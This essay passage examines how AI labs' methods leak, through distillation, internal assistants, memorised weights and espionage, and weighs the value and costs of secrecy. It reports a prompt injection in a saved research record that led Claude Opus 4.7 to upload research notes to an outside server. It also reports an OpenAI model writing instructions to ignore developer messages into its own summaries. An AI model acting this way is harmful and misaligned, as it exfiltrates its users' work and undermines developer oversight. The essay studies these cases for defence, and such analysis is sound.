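Panfilov and colleagues gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a short piece of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and let Kimi continue it. Kimi's answers became more like Claude's, and a few were almost identical. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that the research also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The results are suggestive, but a model could pick up some of Claude's habits from text that other people have published online. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude.

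DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of copied text would be less than 0.1% of the total. Distillation therefore can't have supplied most of the material for the first phase of training such a model. It could still have made a large difference afterwards, when developers use much less data to teach a model to reason or write code. To find out how much difference it made, somebody would have to train two models in the same way, one with the copied text and one without. Only the companies themselves can do this with their own recipes.

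The advisory is poor evidence that laboratories are losing algorithmic secrets, because distillation doesn't require those secrets. Chinese companies may have stolen some as well, but a record of requests to a public model wouldn't show the theft.

### When an assistant can read every team's work

Inside a laboratory, an AI assistant could reveal the recipe itself. At ISL2, the researcher on the data team in the earlier example would have received only a short summary. If she has an assistant that can search every team's code, she may ask it and receive the method, the settings and the notes on failed experiments, bypassing the barrier between the teams without trying to get round any rule.

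Laboratories have a strong reason to give assistants broad access. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. An agent usually does better work if it can read the code around the part it is changing. An engineer who supervises several agents won't see every file they open. At this scale, limiting what engineers can read is of little use if their agents can read everything.

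In 2023 Samsung restricted its employees' use of generative AI after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. A ban on external tools could address that kind of leak, because the code went to an outside supplier. But it would not stop a laboratory's own assistant from passing one team's work to another.

The best figures on what coding agents reveal come from a different setting. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face. They decoded the hidden reasoning and used an AI model to search 315,320 blocks of it for private information. Only 0.3 percent of the blocks contained any, but 328 sessions, or 4.9 percent, leaked at least one sensitive item. The items in sessions from real users included 62 access keys for online services and 33 passwords.

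Some of these leaks were invisible to the people who published them. Of 704 private items in the hidden reasoning of real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Sometimes users had asked the agent to remove sensitive details, and it listed those details in its reasoning as it worked. A laboratory that lets teams exchange saved sessions could spread secrets in the same way. The researchers counted credentials and personal data in public files and did not look for training methods, so the 4.9 percent is not an estimate of how often that would happen.

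Their most relevant experiment for algorithmic secrets was much smaller. They hid an instruction in the saved record of an automated research task, then let Claude Opus 4.7 continue the task. The agent wrote notes about its research methods and uploaded them to an outside server after every change. One demonstration can't show how often such an attack would succeed, but it shows that an agent with legitimate access to a method can send it out without its user intending it.

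Mascellino also reports that, while training an unreleased model, OpenAI found rare cases where the model wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of its own earlier work. One instruction was to ignore messages from developers. Telling an agent to keep a secret is therefore a weak safeguard. Separate software should control which files the agent can open and where it can send data.

The most direct protection is to let an assistant open only what the person asking could open. OpenAI's internal data agent works this way. Shared memory is a possible weakness. If an assistant summarises a restricted document for one user and saves the summary where other users' assistants can find it, the document's permissions no longer protect its contents. For an agent that works for a group, the safe choice is to let it read only what every member may read, but this could make it much less useful for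 combining research from different teams.

### Secrets inside the weights

When an assistant looks up a document, software can check the user's permissions before opening it. If the laboratory has trained the assistant on the document, software can't restrict access in the same way, because training spreads what the model learns over billions of numbers and nobody can attach an access list to the ones that hold a particular secret. Anyone who can use the model might be able to extract that secret.

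A survey by Zhao and colleagues describes work that recovered exact passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that such recovery became easier as models grew. Models memorise little of their training text on average, but rare or oddly formatted text is more vulnerable. This exception is worrying for a laboratory because a configuration file full of unusual settings fits that description well. However, most of the work in the survey concerns personal data and other private text, so it doesn't show how readily a current model would reveal a training method.

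A model trained on internal research needs protection both as a model and for the secrets it contains. Anyone who steals its weights can question it about the laboratory's methods indefinitely. The usual defences for weights, such as egress limits and two-person approval, would not stop a single employee from asking the model about a recipe.

A laboratory can avoid much of this risk by keeping its most sensitive documents out of training data, particularly for models it plans to sell. It could also train a separate version of an internal assistant for each compartment and give each version its own access list, but that would be expensive, and each version would learn from less material. The laboratory could also try to remove a secret after training, though Zhao and colleagues treat removal as a supplement to prevention.

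A laboratory can test how much a model has memorised by planting invented phrases in its training documents and later checking whether the model repeats them. This is easier than waiting for a thief to use false secrets, since the laboratory can ask the questions itself. But the test would detect exact repetition better than understanding, so a model could explain the main idea of a recipe in different words and still pass.

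### Which controls address these leaks

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues rate defences against each kind of attack. They rate query monitoring as highly effective against copying a particular ability and moderately effective against general copying. They rate limits on training data as highly effective against recovery of that data but of little use against distillation. Their ratings summarise other people's research, and they warn that most of the defences lack formal guarantees. A laboratory therefore can't rely on one control against every attack in this table.

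| Leak | Control | Laboratories reporting it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a model's design | Fewer technical details in answers; limits on settings | OpenAI, Google | Whether newer features reveal other details |
| Reasoning traces | Hidden or summarised reasoning | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | How the latest repairs withstand new attacks |
| Behaviour, through distillation | Rate limits; detection of linked accounts | OpenAI | How much these reduce what a copier's model learns |
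| One team's work, through an assistant | Permissions that follow the user | OpenAI, for its data agent | Whether they hold with shared memory and groups of agents |
| Internal documents, through weights | Limits on training data; separate models | Not established | How readily a current model reveals a method it learned |

Outsiders found both flaws in the protection of reasoning traces because they could buy access to the models. They can't buy access to a laboratory's internal assistant, but the laboratory could invite testers. It could put an invented recipe in one compartment and give the testers accounts in another. If the assistant in their accounts produced the recipe, the laboratory would have found a leak without risking a real secret.

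## How long secrets keep their value and what secrecy costs

Stricter protection of a laboratory's methods slows its own researchers, and competitors working on the same problems may find the methods anyway. How much protection is justified therefore depends partly on how long a secret stays valuable. Researchers have tried to estimate this from how fast AI methods improve, but their estimates differ widely.

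### How researchers measure progress in methods

The usual measure is the amount of computing it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If last year's methods took 100 units of computing and this year's take 50, the methods have become twice as efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

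L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more text lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make N and D act as if they were larger by a fixed percentage each year, and they looked for the percentages that best fitted the published results. They found that the computing required for a given performance halved about every eight months. Over a year, that gives:

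2^(12/8) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

Methods therefore became almost three times as efficient each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and not the later training that produced reasoning models. It also assumes that methods are equally good everywhere at any given date. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calls that assumption "clearly false", although the article's author had used it himself. The assumption is a problem for studying secrets because it rules out a laboratory having better methods than its rivals.

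Other estimates are similar, but they don't necessarily confirm the result, because they are of different quantities and could agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three figures that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models.

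Research on newer models points to much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least computing that any model had yet used to reach a given score. That amount fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one combines the results for different scores. The Epoch AI article gives its author's best guess as a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

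MIRI's measure better reflects the position of a competitor trying to catch up. But such estimates can make the methods look more efficient than they are, because researchers usually count only the computing that went into the model itself. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier model's abilities for 3 percent of the computing. Its developers distilled it from the earlier model, so they needed that model first.

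### A few large ideas

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the roughly 22,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Together these improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, and the researchers estimated from other studies that the improvements they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten.

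Most of the remainder seems to come from ideas that save more computation as models grow. The researchers compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of training in 2023, which let them account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The move to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla finding about balancing a model's size against its data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these make about 1,300, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else.

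The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the Epoch AI article describes the researchers as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Its author also thinks that better data, which the experiments didn't test, explains much of the progress.

If unpublished methods follow the same pattern, a laboratory's most valuable secrets are few and short, and they are worth most to a thief with a great deal of computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how the efficiency gain from new methods depends on scale. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 calculations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the smaller scale of the company's 2025 model, the gain might be only 2.5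 times. A laboratory estimating what a competitor would gain from a theft should therefore compare the methods at the competitor's scale, not its own.

### OpenAI's record of its own progress

Laboratories have much better data than outsiders but rarely publish it. OpenAI made an exception on 22 November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

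Loss falls when a company uses more computing as well as when it finds better methods. The published record doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's secrets now lose their value seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the methods were already old when they first appeared in a model, and a thief could have stolen them long before any competitor saw the results.

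Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Since GPT-5.2 was far more capable, most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training and reasoning, for which no public series of measurements exists. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss record in reply and similarly notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. It is therefore hardest to estimate how long secrets keep their value for the ones that mattered most between 2023 and 2025.

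### What a year's lead is worth

Suppose that a laboratory spends $100 million on computing for a training run. A competitor wants an equally good model but uses methods that are a year older. At the rate found by Ho and colleagues, the competitor must spend:

$100 million × 2^(12/8) ≈ $283 million

Now suppose that the competitor finds each new method itself within four months:

$100 million × 2^(4/8) ≈ $141 million

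When the lead is a third as long, the extra cost drops from $183 million to $41 million, so the lead is worth less than a quarter as much. The next table repeats the calculation for faster rates of progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Competitor's cost, 12 months behind | Competitor's cost, 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (Ho and colleagues) | $283 million | $141 million |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's author) | $1 billion | $215 million |
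| 60 times (MIRI's higher figure) | $6 billion | $391 million |

Fast progress makes a fixed lead more valuable, because a competitor who stays a year behind is much further behind in a fast field than in a slow one. This holds even though each individual secret is out of date sooner, which people often give as a reason that secrets matter less when the field moves quickly.

Another way to value the lead is by how soon a competitor could make up for it with more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier models doubles every 5.2 months. At the slowest rate in the table, a year's lead in method equals one and a half doublings, or about eight months of growth at Epoch AI's rate. A four-month lead equals less than three months of growth. A company that can't buy enough advanced chips would find either gap harder to close.

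These sums are the value of all of a year's new methods, and a single theft would usually yield much less. If the recipe in the earlier example cuts the computing for a run by 10 percent, it saves a thief $10 million on a $100 million run. The thief saves again on every later run until a better method replaces the recipe.

### How quickly competitors catch up

Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and Google had an experimental reasoning model out by December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, and published a paper explaining its method, so the technique was no longer secret. Anthropic released its own reasoning model in February.

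The four months run from o1's public debut, but OpenAI had been working on the idea for longer. Reuters reported on a forerunner of the project, called Q*, in November 2023, fourteen months before R1. So secrecy may have given OpenAI most of a year's head start, and every competitor then learned from the product launch that the approach worked.

Releasing a similar product is also easier than matching the leader's pace of improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist compares the laboratories on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also doubled, but only in late 2025, months after it had released its own reasoning model. He suggests that Anthropic took that long to apply reinforcement learning on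 a large scale. Others credit the later change to AI agents that help with research, and the data are too sparse to show which explanation is correct. If nostalgebraist is right, the idea spread in months but learning to use it well took about a year, roughly as one would expect of tacit knowledge.

Models with public weights lag in a similar way. In late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and still some months behind the strongest American models.

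### Why a short lag isn't evidence of theft

A competitor can catch up in four months without stealing anything. It may already have been working on the same idea or have read the same papers, and it can hire people who know roughly what to try. It can also learn from the product. According to an Epoch AI article, DeepSeek's speed is less mysterious if methods improve several times a year and the company used a lot of distillation.

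Independent discovery is common even when the first discoverer keeps quiet. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT found the same method in 1977 and published it. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret for 24 years, until 1997, but lost its exclusive use of the method after four.

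A long lag is equally poor evidence that nobody has stolen a method, since a thief may lack the computers to use it or may hide the results. Evidence of copying has to be more specific, such as an arbitrary setting or uncorrected mistake that two laboratories are unlikely to have arrived at separately.

### What secrecy did at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is the usual historical comparison. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer won an exception for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Scientists there could talk across divisions and attend a regular colloquium on the laboratory's main problems, because Oppenheimer believed this would help them solve those problems faster.

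Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, later described how strict secrecy could slow the work. The army had assigned technically skilled recruits to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they finished nine problems in three months, which is nine times the rate. Feynman told this story decades later, so the figures may not be exact, and the recruits had also gained experience and found better ways of organising the work. Even so, he was surely right that people solve problems better when they understand them.

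The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and the machinist David Greenglass passed on sketches of parts. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Stricter compartments might have limited what Hall and Greenglass learned, but they would have done much less to limit Fuchs, whose job was to work on the part of the design that the Soviet Union most needed. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, but thought that the supply of uranium did more to set its pace. A shortage of computing power could similarly slow someone who stole AI methods.

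Los Alamos had security advantages that no AI company has. It was an isolated army post in wartime, censors read the mail, and scientists couldn't readily leave for a competitor. Spies succeeded even there, which is a reason to doubt that a company could keep every secret from a determined state. The case is weaker evidence about criminals or competitors, who have fewer resources and no ideology to offer. The secret also kept its value for an unusually long time, because the same bomb design stayed useful for years.

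### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

Better data exist on the harm to later research. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

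In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross compared companies' patenting in fields where they had received secrecy orders with their patenting in other fields. The companies moved away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. Secrecy also delayed commercial use of the inventions and reduced later work that built on them. But the policy does seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

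The loss of follow-on work probably applies to AI too, since outsiders can't build on a training method they have never read about. The shift to other fields applies less well, because wartime inventors couldn't sell or patent what they had made, while a laboratory that hides its training method can sell the resulting model to millions of people. Gross's results are therefore a better guide to what would happen if a government classified AI research than to what happens when a company keeps its own secrets. His study also can't show how much the orders hindered foreign spies, who don't depend on published patents.

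### What outsiders can no longer check

Secrecy about methods also makes it harder to judge how dangerous AI development is. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

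That is a legitimate reason, and METR had secured the right to say when its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Publishing the loss records was a compromise that gave away less, because a loss record shows how good the results are without explaining how to get them. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wants laboratories to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic published its own record twelve days later, which suggests that one laboratory's openness can make it easier for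 another to follow.

### How much to protect

Aschenbrenner and others argue that laboratories should lock down their secrets now, and they have a strong argument about timing. The strictest measures take years to set up, so a laboratory that waits for its most important discovery will be too late to protect it. If AI systems take over most research, a stolen method could also help a competitor find the next one. Better methods also weaken any control that relies on the cost of computing. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues found, a $100 million training run would cost about $4.4 million three years later, which many more groups could afford.

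Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the last part of this argument, since small groups would gain much less from the stolen methods than a large laboratory would. Secrecy between states can also be dangerous. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Security then has to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress, because a government that couldn't see inside a rival's laboratory might assume the rival was too far ahead. This is an objection to perfect secrecy, which nobody is close to achieving, and it doesn't justify leaving a code repository open.

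A secret can be worth keeping even if it eventually leaks. If better security delayed competitors by eight months instead of four, the competitor in the example would pay $200 million for its training run instead of $141 million. The short life of secrets is still a reasonable argument for spending the money on protecting weights instead. A company gains little from guarding a method that competitors will discover in four months, whereas a stolen model works on the day of the theft. Weights are also easier to guard, so each dollar probably buys more protection. However, stolen weights lose value too, as newer models replace them.

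Advocates of openness draw on a long tradition in computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military code should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Outsiders who can study a system find its faults sooner, and a company that relies on hiding the design may neglect better defences. If an AI training method were published, independent researchers could look for dangerous flaws in it before every laboratory had adopted it. Openness would also make it harder for a few executives to control a very powerful technology that nobody else understands.

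Kerckhoffs's rule fits some of a laboratory's secrets better than others. It applies well to the design of a security system or a safety test, which ought to work even when an attacker has read about it. It fits a training recipe poorly, because the recipe's commercial value depends on competitors not knowing it, and publication destroys that value. This is consistent with Hall and colleagues, who write about transparency in AI rather than the protection of secrets and say that their principles don't require anyone to disclose every detail.

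The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer. When a company gives evaluators confidential access, as Anthropic did with METR, somebody outside the company knows what it is doing. But the company chose the evaluators, decided what they could publish, and could refuse access next time. A legal right of access for inspectors would be a firmer safeguard, and the inspectors could still keep the methods secret.

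Secrecy can also slow the spread of safety methods, because a laboratory often can't publish the safety part of a method and keep the rest secret. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models less likely to give harmful answers and also made them much better products. If a laboratory had kept it secret, its competitors' models would have been worse and less safe for a while.
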